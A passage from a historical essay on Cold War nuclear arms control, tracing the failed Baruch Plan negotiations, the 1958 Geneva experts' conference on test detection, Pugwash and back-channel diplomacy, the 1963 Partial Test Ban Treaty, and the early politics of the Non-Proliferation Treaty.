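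Negotiators might have broken these steps into smaller ones, so that each side gave up a little at a time, but they never got that far. The Americans would say only that they would dispose of their bombs once effective safeguards were in place, and Soviet delegates reasonably asked who would decide when that was. In 1947 the two sides could not even agree on a definition of "destruction". The Americans cared most about what would happen to the nuclear fuel from a dismantled bomb, and the Soviet representative refused to discuss controlling the fuel separately from destroying the weapons.

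### The talks from June to December

The Americans had most of the Commission behind them from the start. Six other governments announced their approval on the day Gromyko spoke. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, a telegram from Moscow, reported that the Soviet press had covered these endorsements and quoted Gromyko at length, but had not yet described Baruch's proposal. Baruch's team did not want to reject the Soviet proposal openly so early in the talks, so it leaked word to American newspapers, through anonymous sources, that the delegation could not accept it.

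In July, Gromyko told one of the Commission's committees that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The delegates then put off the political argument and waited for a committee of scientists to report on whether control was technically possible. The scientists found nothing in the available facts to suggest that it was impossible. Their Soviet colleague called the conclusions hypothetical because the information behind them was incomplete, which was a fair objection, since most of it came from two American publications. Experts from rival states had still come close to agreement on the technical question, but this made no difference to the negotiation, because the governments disagreed about who should act first and who could enter whose territory.

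Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov sounded conciliatory when he arrived in New York in October, so American officials expected mild criticism at most. Instead, he attacked the plan and insulted Baruch in his speech to the General Assembly. Baruch, meanwhile, had become preoccupied with small changes in American public support. By then, both governments were speaking largely to audiences outside the negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the US administration had given up on an agreement by mid-1946 and continued negotiating for propaganda.

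At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the Atomic Energy Commission approved a report that drew largely on the American proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe at one point place this vote in the Security Council, but Wu makes it clear that the Commission cast it and submitted the report to the Council on 31 December. This matters because the Commission could only make recommendations, and two abstentions could not block a report there. In the Council, the Soviet Union had a veto, and a system of atomic control that left it out would have had little purpose.

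Baruch and his staff then resigned. The Council could not agree and returned the question to the Commission in March 1947. In September that year the Commission approved a second report, and this time the Soviet Union voted against it. A third report, in May 1948, recorded an impasse. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution to approve all three reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, but the vote was not binding. The talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

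### How secrecy worked against agreement

American negotiators believed that time was on their side, largely because of General Groves. He based his usual estimate of twenty years for a Soviet bomb partly on a low view of Soviet industry and partly on his belief that the Soviets lacked good uranium ore. The United States was trying to corner the world's supply through the Combined Development Trust, and in December 1945 Groves claimed that the trust controlled 97 percent of uranium output. He treated this effort as a state secret, so people who heard his estimate could not examine the reasons for it or ask what would happen if Soviet engineers learned to use poorer ore.

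Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard had disagreed with Groves in 1944 and 1945, but the rules against sharing information between parts of the Manhattan Project kept them from arguing their case properly. Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves. A government that expects to be the only one with a weapon until the mid-1960s can wait for its rival to agree to its terms. It would have had more reason to compromise if it had expected a rival bomb within four years. Baruch's confidence fits the longer estimate. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, quotes him as saying that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it".

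American officials knew little about their own arsenal. In January 1946 military planners picked 17 Soviet cities as targets and called for 98 bombs, with another 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Even Truman had no clear idea of the number, and he was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947. The stockpile the Americans refused to surrender was far smaller than most of them imagined. Knowing the true figure would not have made Gromyko's proposal acceptable to them, because the proposal would also have ended production. But the figure might have led someone in Washington to ask how much bargaining power seven bombs could provide.

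In February 1946, while Lilienthal's board was still at work, newspapers reported that Soviet spies had been operating in Canada and the United States. Groves may have leaked the story, though Zaidi and Dafoe note that the leak could also have come from the FBI or the Justice Department. Public and government support for international control fell. The reports also helped those who wanted the military to run atomic energy at home, and Truman refused to back civilian control after they appeared. Some scientists became more cautious as rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate their colleagues at Oak Ridge. Historians disagree about how much the affair changed American policy towards Moscow. Relations were already getting worse that winter, and Groves later played down the importance of the spying.

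In July, Congress wrote some of this caution into the Atomic Energy Act. The act set up a civilian commission but barred the government from sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards existed. An approved treaty would have overridden the act where the two conflicted, so the act did not rule out a deal. But a Soviet diplomat could have read it as evidence that the Americans meant to keep what they had.

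Secrecy did much less to slow the Soviet programme. Summerscales (2026) acknowledges in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history published by Los Alamos, that Soviet intelligence was getting information from the laboratory. The US government also published an official account of the bomb project, the Smyth Report, in August 1945, partly to show the public what it could safely know. Groves supported publication and thought the report would be of little use to Moscow, but the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation.

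### Could control have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would probably not have saved international control. Their account of the Soviet side relies heavily on the historians David Holloway, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko. In this account, Stalin fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945. He did not seem to fear atomic weapons or an arms race, and he did not want foreign inspectors on Soviet soil.

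Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Holloway cites the remark in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Gromyko was well placed to know, but his version also spares Moscow some of the blame by making both leaders equally unwilling. Papers from Stalin's files, most of them from the last three months of 1946, are better evidence. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, they show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. This leaves a little room for doubt about what Stalin might have accepted.

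Any leader in his place would have faced a more general obstacle. To be sure that the Soviet Union had no secret programme, the United States would have needed inspectors with access to much of the country. Those inspectors would also have learned where Soviet industry and defences were weak, at a time when the Americans had atomic bombs and the Soviets did not. Less intrusive inspections would have protected Soviet secrets but left the Americans open to surprise. Political scientists call this the trade-off between transparency and security, and in 1946 there may have been no level of inspection that satisfied both governments.

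The Americans were not firmly committed either. Many of the officials who supported international control did so weakly, or because they expected to lose nothing. They thought the United States would be safe if Moscow accepted the plan, and that the public would blame the Soviets if Moscow refused. Truman lost interest by mid-1946 as he became convinced that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. By then the two governments were in dispute over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. Zaidi and Dafoe find that only very different circumstances would have helped, such as equal military power on both sides, less conflict over Europe and Asia, or a new Soviet leadership if Stalin had died early.

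Critics of Baruch start with his stand on the veto. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who had worked on arms control in the State Department, argues that it allowed the Soviets to oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", over UN politics rather than atomic control. In 1947, Soviet delegates proposed letting the control authority make some decisions by majority vote. Bechhoefer thinks the Americans should have explored this, because it would have moved the argument from the veto to the less sensitive subject of the authority's powers. Wu blames Baruch's inflexibility for the missed chance, but Baruch had resigned before the Soviets made this proposal, so his successors must share the blame.

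The Soviets also rejected proposals that the consultants had made before Baruch was involved. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said that inspection could not be reconciled with national sovereignty. The consultants' plan included both, and it went further on ownership than the Commission's first report, which was the immediate target of Gromyko's remark and did not insist that the agency own the mines. If Baruch had presented the Acheson-Lilienthal Report unchanged, he would have avoided the dispute over the veto but not the larger ones over ownership and inspection. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were "cautiously interested" in the earlier report, but cites no evidence, and they could have expressed polite interest without committing to anything. The deadlock also lasted almost three years after Baruch left.

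The lack of private talks with Moscow is harder to dismiss. Oppenheimer later criticised Washington for relying on UN forums that had no real diplomatic power instead of dealing directly with Soviet leaders at the highest level. Bohr had asked for an approach to Moscow in 1944, before either government had a public position to defend. Wu reports that some later writers have suggested Moscow might have softened its stand on inspectors if the United States had recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence. An American negotiator could have asked in a private talk whether Stalin was interested in such a trade, but could not have proposed it at a public session of the UN.

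It seems unlikely that Stalin would have agreed to international control in private talks. He already had a bomb programme under way, and he regarded scientific cooperation chiefly as a way to extract American knowledge. Byrnes's talks in Moscow in December 1945 had produced only the UN commission. An American senator would also have found it hard to support a deal over Eastern Europe. Oppenheimer gave up on the talks and in 1947 asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from them. With earlier private contact, the Americans would probably have learned sooner that international ownership and intrusive inspection were out of the question. They might then have tried for something smaller, and both sides might have avoided six months of public accusations. That would have been useful, though well short of the international control that both American plans proposed.

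Disagreement among American leaders took a different form from disagreement between the two rival governments. A small group in Washington reached agreement, but the president then handed its work to Baruch, and he and the group distrusted each other. Baruch repaired part of the damage by briefing the Senate's atomic energy committee two days before he spoke at the UN, and its members seemed to welcome his plan. The Senate might well have consented to a treaty on those terms, but nobody can be sure because no treaty reached it. By June, American leaders had agreed on a text, and some of them were content to see Moscow reject it.

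Washington and Moscow had no comparable agreement to lose. The consultants had not asked what the Soviet Union might accept, and Baruch paid more attention to punishing Soviet violations than to obtaining Soviet consent. Each change that reassured Congress, such as an end to the veto or a guarantee that the United States would give up its bombs last, made the plan less attractive to Moscow. In Putnam's terms, Baruch stayed within the American win-set, but that win-set probably did not overlap with Stalin's.

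### What later safeguards owe to the plan

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would share some nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to build weapons. His proposal led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. Summerscales describes the agency as a weaker version of the authority in the Baruch Plan, and credits the 1946 proposals with the principle of restricting nuclear materials more than information, which later non-proliferation schemes followed. By the 1950s prospectors had found that uranium was more common than people had believed in 1946, so international ownership of every mine was no longer practical.

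The IAEA's debt to the 1946 proposals is real but easy to exaggerate. The agency mainly regulates and oversees plants owned by nations and companies, an arrangement close to the one Lilienthal's board had rejected. Some of the board's fears came true. Summerscales names France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received help for peaceful nuclear programs and later built weapons.

Soviet leaders continued to resist foreign inspectors for decades after Stalin's death. Advances in satellites, seismic sensors and air sampling eased the problem by allowing governments to detect some nuclear activities from outside a country's borders, so verification no longer depended entirely on admitting inspectors.

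## Scientists, envoys and the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty

By the mid-1950s the American and Soviet governments had moved from arguing about who should own the world's uranium to arguing about nuclear tests. A test ban was a much smaller aim than international control, but it still took them until 1963 to achieve part of it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed that August, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. By then scientists from both sides had been meeting for six years, some privately and some on their governments' instructions. The official experts had worked hardest on underground explosions.

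### Pugwash

Nuclear testing became a public issue in March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, in the Pacific, exploded with far more force than expected and showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout. One of the crew died. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein and nine others had also signed. It warned that hydrogen bombs put the future of the human race in doubt, and asked scientists to meet and discuss the danger. The youngest signatory, the physicist Joseph Rotblat (2001), recalled that preparations for a conference with Soviet scientists had begun soon after Stalin died in 1953.

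In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash, on the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the event. None of them represented a government or organisation. They wanted to influence governments, keep a channel open between scientists in East and West, and educate the public. A small committee, which mostly met in London, chose the topics and guests for later conferences.

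Eaton's money became a problem for Pugwash. He was openly friendly towards the Soviet Union, and in September 1960 he told the press that "his" scientists would meet next in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. According to Sachse, the three American members of the committee reacted more strongly than anyone in Washington. Pugwash broke with Eaton to protect its neutrality, and in the 1960s the host country's science academy paid for each conference. But academies in communist countries were hardly independent of the state, so the suspicion remained that the Soviet guests spoke for their government. Kraft and colleagues note that some critics went further, describing Western scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy.

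The suspicion was reasonable, since Soviet scientists could not attend without official permission. But a Soviet guest who spoke for his government was in some ways more useful than one who didn't, because his Western colleagues could learn from him what Moscow might accept. The Americans could offer nothing equivalent, and this difference caused trouble in 1962.

### The Conference of Experts, 1958

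The Soviet Union at first wanted a ban before any monitoring system, while the United States wanted monitoring first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that experts from both sides work out how to detect violations. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that ending tests was a political decision, not a scientific one, but agreed to the talks in May. Richards and Zavales (1996) explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (a comprehensive test ban treaty, which would also cover underground tests) that the two governments never settled what the meeting was for. Eisenhower had called such studies "necessary preliminaries" to political decisions. Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would follow, but the Americans meant to find out whether one was possible.

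The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Unlike Pugwash, these were official talks, although few of the participants were diplomats. James Fisk led an American team of physicists and seismologists, and the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers. The Soviet delegation, under Yevgeni Fedorov, included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. British, French and Canadian scientists joined the Western side. Scoville wrote in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for American intelligence officers, that Czechoslovak, Polish and Romanian delegates presented papers that the Soviets had apparently written for them.

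In 1958 the experts agreed that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal explosions in the air, and that sound travelling through water would reveal those in the oceans. A deep underground explosion gives off only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts accepted only one way to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first wave should lift the ground at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should make the ground drop at some of them. For this "first motion" test, the Western scientists wanted clear signals from at least five stations.

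The number of stations therefore depended on the smallest bomb they had to identify. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 posts and said that existing earthquake stations could do the rest. The Western side answered that a host government could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires in its own station. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events as small as one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British team, suggested a compromise, and the conference recommended 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships. Each land post would have about 30 specialists. The network would identify at least 90 percent of seismic events equivalent to five kilotons or more, leaving between 20 and 100 suspicious events a year for inspectors to visit.

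The whole calculation for underground tests rested on Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada in September 1957. It was the only fully contained underground test anyone had carried out.

Scoville thought the conference had taught the Americans something about Soviet intentions. Many had suspected that Moscow wanted a weak system so that it could test in secret. But the Soviet delegates pressed for a network that could detect very small explosions, and they accepted foreign observers on sampling flights, 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet soil and, in principle, inspections. Every Western delegate who discussed the subject had changed his mind. Scoville predicted that the Soviet Union would openly abandon a moratorium before it risked being caught cheating, which it did three years later.

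The experts left the politicians to decide which suspicious events would be inspected. Western delegates wanted an inspection of every unidentified one. The Soviets wanted a control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. This revived the dispute that had followed Baruch's speech in 1946.

### How the agreement came apart

Political negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. That month the United States had set off another series of underground explosions in Nevada, Hardtack II. On 5 January 1959 the American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin that the results seemed to show that first motion was harder to read than the experts had thought, and that far more earthquakes would resemble a bomb of a given size. These findings implied that the recommended network was reliable only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, not five.

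Fisk, who had led the American team the previous summer, told officials in Washington that the new data were considerably more reliable than those from Rainier, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. But only two of the eight Hardtack explosions had produced usable seismic records. The Air Force seismologist Carl Romney then told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion.

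Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the military, raised a second problem. A bomb in a tight hole crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong seismic wave. Latter reasoned that if the bomb hung in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls would be too low to deform the rock permanently, and the signal might be as much as 300 times weaker. A government panel led by Lloyd Berkner thought a tenfold reduction was more likely, but even that would have made a fairly large explosion look like a small one.

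The Soviets were outraged, and asked why anyone serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. When technical talks resumed late in 1959, they refused to draw conclusions from Hardtack because the instruments differed from those that the 1958 conference had specified. That objection was legalistic, but they had stronger ones. Fewer than 30 of the stations that had recorded the two useful explosions were calibrated well enough to measure their size. The Americans had also averaged in readings from a zone, roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, where the structure of the earth weakens seismic waves. According to a history in Physics Today, the experts interpreted the data along national lines. They ended up writing separate American, British and Soviet statements. By this point the Geneva scientists did not share standards for judging evidence, as members of Haas's epistemic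 communities do.

The Soviet side was closer to the truth, though perhaps by luck, since it had relied on simplified theory. Romney had estimated that between 100 and 500 of his ambiguous earthquakes were in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales write, seismologists could see that the true number was about zero. First motion proved unreliable because background noise usually hides the first movement of a weak signal. The method that did work, which researchers established too late for the negotiations, compares waves that pass through the earth with waves that travel along its surface. Explosions produce surface waves much less efficiently than earthquakes do.

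In February 1960 the Americans tried to avoid the problem by proposing to ban only those underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. To relate magnitude *m* to explosive yield *Y* in kilotons, their experts apparently used the formula

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

which puts the limit at about 19 kilotons. In March the Soviets accepted the figure, although they also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests and would not agree to a number of inspections. Later measurements showed that magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and to only 2.5 kilotons at what became the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, because rock varies in how well it transmits the shock. The treaty would have let the Americans test bombs about four times as large as the Soviets could, and neither delegation knew it.

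All three nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 with the largest test series yet conducted, including a bomb of about 58 megatons. The Geneva talks ended the following January without a signed agreement.

### Black boxes and the number of inspections

Pugwash held its tenth conference in London in September 1962. The physicist Freeman Dyson (1962) reported in *Pugwash 1962* that everyone who had also attended the small Cambridge meeting in August found that one more pleasant and much more useful. But at the big, formal London conference, three American and three Soviet scientists signed a proposal for sealed, unmanned seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes". Of its contributions to the test ban, Pugwash later claimed the most credit for this proposal.

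Under the scheme, as the Federation of American Scientists described it, governments would install sealed recorders in areas with many earthquakes, and an international body or the other side would help run them and collect the data. Because of the seal, the host could not switch the wires or otherwise tamper with a recorder unnoticed. No foreign staff would have to live on Soviet territory. Nearby instruments also pick up weak tremors better than distant ones, so scientists could identify more earthquakes as earthquakes, leaving fewer events for inspectors to visit.

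The boxes could not prove that an explosion had taken place. As Scoville had explained in 1958, a government could always claim that a deep test had been an earthquake, and somebody might have to drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample to show otherwise. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament in November 1962 that the boxes might reduce the number of unidentified events but would not remove the need for verification (Hansard, 1962).

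In March 1959 Berkner's panel had already recommended unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions, according to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*. Pugwash's contribution was to get Soviet participants to put their names to a similar proposal. That autumn the Soviet government took up the proposal, and in November it suggested at the Geneva disarmament talks that black boxes could replace both internationally supervised stations and inspectors.

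Khrushchev seems to have overestimated the authority of the American signatories. In December he wrote to President Kennedy as though the US government had already agreed to the scheme. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that the three Americans had spoken only for themselves, had not discussed the matter with responsible officials, and included no seismologist. He added that he had heard of the scheme as a Soviet proposal. The Pugwash rule that everyone attends as an individual had allowed six people to agree quickly, but each government then assumed that the other backed their proposal.

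A more damaging misunderstanding concerned inspections. In 1961 the United States wanted 20 a year in the Soviet Union. Moscow offered three, then withdrew the offer the next year. Both countries became more flexible after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, discussed numbers with Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, and Khrushchev came away thinking that Washington might accept between two and four. Dean told Kennedy that he had mentioned only eight to ten. Khrushchev offered two or three and apparently believed that he had met the American terms, while Kennedy had hoped for a Soviet increase to match his own reduction.

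William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, held private talks with two Soviet representatives in January 1963. They got as far as exchanging lists of possible sites and measurements of seismic noise. Kennedy had complained that the three sites Khrushchev first suggested for black boxes were outside the main earthquake zones, where the boxes would be least useful. Khrushchev agreed to move two of them, but the Americans wanted at least seven boxes and the Soviets would accept three. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that the United States eventually lowered its demand for inspections to seven, while Moscow stayed at three.

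A compromise at five inspections might have failed anyway. In hearings that March, Romney testified that muffling could weaken a signal by a factor of 200, and a group of Republican congressmen was already campaigning against the talks. Richards and Zavales doubt that a comprehensive treaty could have won enough votes in Congress even if the negotiators had agreed on a number with Moscow. In Putnam's terms, the win-sets probably did not overlap, and the misunderstanding about Dean's offer had hidden this for a few weeks.

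### Norman Cousins and the talks in Moscow

Norman Cousins, editor of the American magazine *Saturday Review*, told the broadcaster WGBH that Eisenhower had asked him in 1959 to start a dialogue between private American and Soviet citizens, because diplomats feared that any conciliatory remark would look like weakness. This led to the Dartmouth Conferences. One was about to begin in Massachusetts when the Cuban missile crisis broke out, and the participants passed messages between Khrushchev, Kennedy and Pope John XXIII. Because of these contacts, the Vatican chose Cousins to visit Khrushchev in December 1962 and ask for the release of a Ukrainian archbishop, which he obtained.

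Khrushchev gave Cousins perhaps two hours and sent him to see a colleague named Zhukov. Cousins described the conversations to the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, whose notes are in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*. Zhukov had told Cousins that Khrushchev needed results to justify seeking agreements with the West, and that Soviet attitudes would change if he got none. He said that Khrushchev had been convinced three inspections would be enough, claimed that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had said so himself, and added that the Soviet leaders now felt "hoodwinked".

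This information about politics in Moscow was useful and reached a senior official directly, but it was second-hand. The timing is also puzzling. Kennedy's letter rejecting Khrushchev's figure was dated 28 December, so either Zhukov meant an earlier refusal or Cousins had mixed in things he learned later. Zhukov also had good reason to exaggerate Khrushchev's difficulties, because doing so made a small Soviet offer look generous.

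Cousins returned to the Soviet Union in April 1963. Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin began a meeting with Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, by discussing Cousins's wish to see Khrushchev again, according to a transcript in the National Security Archive's *April 5, 1963 Conversation between Secretary of State Dean Rusk*. Both governments evidently took Cousins seriously, but it is much less clear whether he changed anything. Cousins (1971), in *The improbable triumvirate Khrushchev, Kennedy, and Pope John*, credited the hopeful mood of 1963 largely to those three men, but he was hardly a neutral witness because he had carried messages among them.

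On 10 June Kennedy announced in a speech at American University, in Washington, that the three governments would hold talks in Moscow, and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere. On 2 July Khrushchev said that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, space and the oceans, and for the first time he did not also insist on a moratorium on underground tests. The United States agreed the next day.

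Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, with instructions to try for a comprehensive ban and settle for a partial one. The talks opened on 15 July. Frank Press, the only seismologist on the American team, asked to meet his Soviet counterparts and heard that they were all out of town or otherwise unavailable. Within days Harriman gave up on banning underground tests, and the negotiators turned to a draft that the United States and Britain had published in August 1962. They finished on 25 July. The treaty had five short articles and did not provide for control posts, black boxes or inspectors, so each party would monitor the others with its own equipment.

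### How Kennedy got the treaty through the Senate

Kennedy wanted far more than the necessary two thirds of the Senate, because he hoped the treaty would be the first of several. He thought he needed the support of most scientists and of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. General Maxwell Taylor, their chairman, told senators that the military would recommend the treaty on four conditions: an extensive programme of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better means of detecting violations. Kennedy had backed these "safeguards" in private conversations with the Chiefs.

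Glenn Seaborg, who then ran the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that this support may have secured the Chiefs' favourable testimony, but "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". The support seems to have been necessary, because without the Chiefs the president would have had little with which to answer Edward Teller, the physicist most closely associated with the hydrogen bomb, who told senators that ratification would give away the country's future safety. The directors of the two weapons laboratories also disagreed in public, with John Foster of Livermore urging the Senate to reject the treaty and Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos supporting it only if the government kept up vigorous underground testing.

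Outside Congress, the Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which Cousins helped to organise, campaigned for ratification. It may have reassured hesitant senators, but the Chiefs' testimony dealt more directly with their main worry, security. The Senate consented in September by 80 votes to 19, with 66 needed. Kennedy had settled the text with Moscow and then made concessions to win his own military's support, while Byrnes and Baruch had each managed only the foreign or the domestic side. The deal with the military probably did more to shape the arms race than the agreement with Moscow.

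### What moved the governments

The chronology suggests that the 1962 Pugwash conference in London had little influence on the treaty, although British Pugwash credits it with the black-box idea and says that the meeting and the discussions after it influenced the signing. Eisenhower had proposed a ban limited to atmospheric and ocean tests in April 1959, and the draft that Harriman used came out on 27 August 1962, shortly before the conference. The black boxes were meant for a comprehensive ban and do not appear in the treaty. At most, they kept the two governments talking over the winter. There is a stronger case that Pugwash participants influenced the missile defence treaty of 1972.

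The Cuban crisis explains the timing better. Khrushchev wrote that its end made it possible to settle the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. Yet the crisis ended in October, and the talks on inspections still failed in January. Fear of war therefore made both leaders willing to negotiate but did not settle the terms.

Fallout helps explain why the treaty focused on atmospheric tests. The nuclear powers set off more tests in 1962 than in any other year, and scientists warned about radioactive iodine in milk. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, a talk to a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima, von Hippel (2025) argues that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. He regards the treaty as an environmental measure rather than arms control. His examples include the chemist Linus Pauling, who protested outside the White House, and Andrei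 Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and pleaded with Khrushchev for fewer large tests. Pugwash was an early forum for research on fallout, and its influence on opinion is easier to believe than its influence on the treaty's text. But protest cannot explain why the treaty came in 1963, because it had been growing since 1954 without stopping the tests.

A realist would point out that the treaty required the parties to give up little. The United States and the Soviet Union had just completed large series of atmospheric tests. American strategy was moving towards attacks on Soviet weapons, which reduced the need for very large warheads, and since Rainier the weapons laboratories had known how to test underground. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. France and China, which still wanted to test in the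 atmosphere, refused to sign. All this fits the realist view that states give up what they no longer need, though that view doesn't quite explain why the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty without enthusiasm and demanded compensation.

### Why underground tests stayed legal

The treaty fits Haas's claim that experts shape the substance of an agreement even where power decides whether there will be one. Its ban closely matched what the scientists of 1958 had found easy to detect, and it left out the tests they had found hard to detect. Eisenhower had made this connection explicit in 1959, when he proposed banning the tests that could be policed. By 1963 neither government needed foreign inspectors to detect an explosion in the air. The least controversial work of the Geneva conference was therefore probably the most useful, while its elaborate plan for underground tests was never carried out.

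The experts' mistaken pessimism also gave opponents of a comprehensive ban a respectable technical argument and made inspections seem more necessary than they were. Richards and Zavales calculate that the 170-post network, which was never built, would have monitored explosions about ten times smaller than American policy required in 1963. By the late 1960s seismologists could meet the American standard without it. The failed talks had helped make this possible, because the government followed the advice of Berkner's panel and raised annual spending on seismology from about $0.7 million to many times that amount.

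Better seismology would not necessarily have produced a comprehensive treaty in 1963. The Joint Chiefs wanted underground tests to develop weapons, regardless of how well tests could be detected. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy, and a more accurate network would have reduced the number of inspections without settling whether to allow any. American seismologists did not set up instruments near a Soviet test site until 1986. The experts in Geneva had studied whether a ban could be monitored, but neither government had asked them whether its own weapons laboratories were prepared to stop testing.

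## The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain between two superpowers

A country could sign the 1963 test ban and still build a bomb, provided it tested underground. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, expected eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* gives his list as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. The main response was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. American and Soviet officials wrote its central articles in private before presenting them to other countries. The talks were official, unlike the Pugwash meetings, but excluded almost all the governments that the treaty would bind.

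### The fleet that blocked a treaty

The idea came from Ireland, a small neutral country. In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution calling for an agreement under which nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons and other states would not make or acquire any. Washington and Moscow both voted for the resolution, but they disagreed about what it meant.

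The United States wanted to create a multilateral force, a fleet of ships carrying nuclear missiles, with mixed crews from several NATO countries, including West Germany. American officials hoped that a share in the fleet would keep the Germans from wanting their own bomb. They argued that the force was compatible with the Irish resolution because Washington would keep control of the weapons. The Soviet government found any German access intolerable. In December 1964 Gromyko, by then foreign minister, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that Moscow would regard the force in any form as a "hostile act". He added that the Soviet Union could not rely on locks or assurances, because a government could change its policy.

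West Germany's foreign minister had said that his country could renounce nuclear weapons only after the force existed, but Moscow would not sign a treaty that allowed it. Putnam's model deals with domestic opponents, but here an ally had close to a veto over what Washington could offer.

Some American officials wanted to put the treaty first, according to the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), a declassified internal history. In May 1964 William Foster, the agency's head, suggested offering Moscow a treaty that banned non-nuclear countries from making bombs but did not cover transfers. In August he warned that there might soon be 10 nuclear powers and later 20. The State Department replied that reassuring Moscow about the fleet would damage relations with West Germany, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the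 time was wrong.

China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. At a meeting that November, Rusk asked whether the United States should go on opposing the spread of nuclear weapons at all. He wondered why it should always be America that had to use them against China, and thought it might sometimes be desirable for Japan and India to have their own.

### The Gilpatric Committee

President Lyndon Johnson set up a committee that month to advise him on the question. Its chairman, Roswell Gilpatric, had recently stepped down as deputy secretary of defense. The other members included Allen Dulles, a former director of the CIA; Alfred Gruenther, a retired general who had commanded NATO's forces in Europe; and George Kistiakowsky and Herbert York, scientists with long experience of weapons policy. Arthur Watson came from IBM, William Webster from the electricity industry and James Perkins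 from Cornell University. Two members had taken part in earlier attempts to control nuclear weapons. John McCloy had served on Acheson's committee in 1946, and Arthur Dean had held the conversation about inspections that Khrushchev misread in 1962.

According to a task force report from the Belfer Center (2025), Gilpatric asked the members to decide whether the United States should try to prevent any more countries from getting the bomb or accept a limited number of new nuclear states. There was a serious argument for the second option, since an Indian or Japanese bomb might help balance China's.

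The members of the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation disagreed at first but came to support prevention unanimously. In their report of January 1965, they argued that the spread of nuclear weapons would not stop at one or two friendly countries. If India or Japan built a bomb, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would probably follow, and it would then be unrealistic to expect restraint from Germany. Each new arsenal would also reduce American influence and might eventually threaten American cities.

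The committee recommended a treaty as part of a much wider programme:

- The government should press hard for the widest possible non-proliferation treaty, without waiting for a decision on the shared nuclear force.
- It should offer India protection against nuclear attack in return for a promise not to build a bomb, and help India to gain prestige through civilian science.
- It should prepare economic restrictions strong enough to reverse any country's decision to acquire nuclear weapons.
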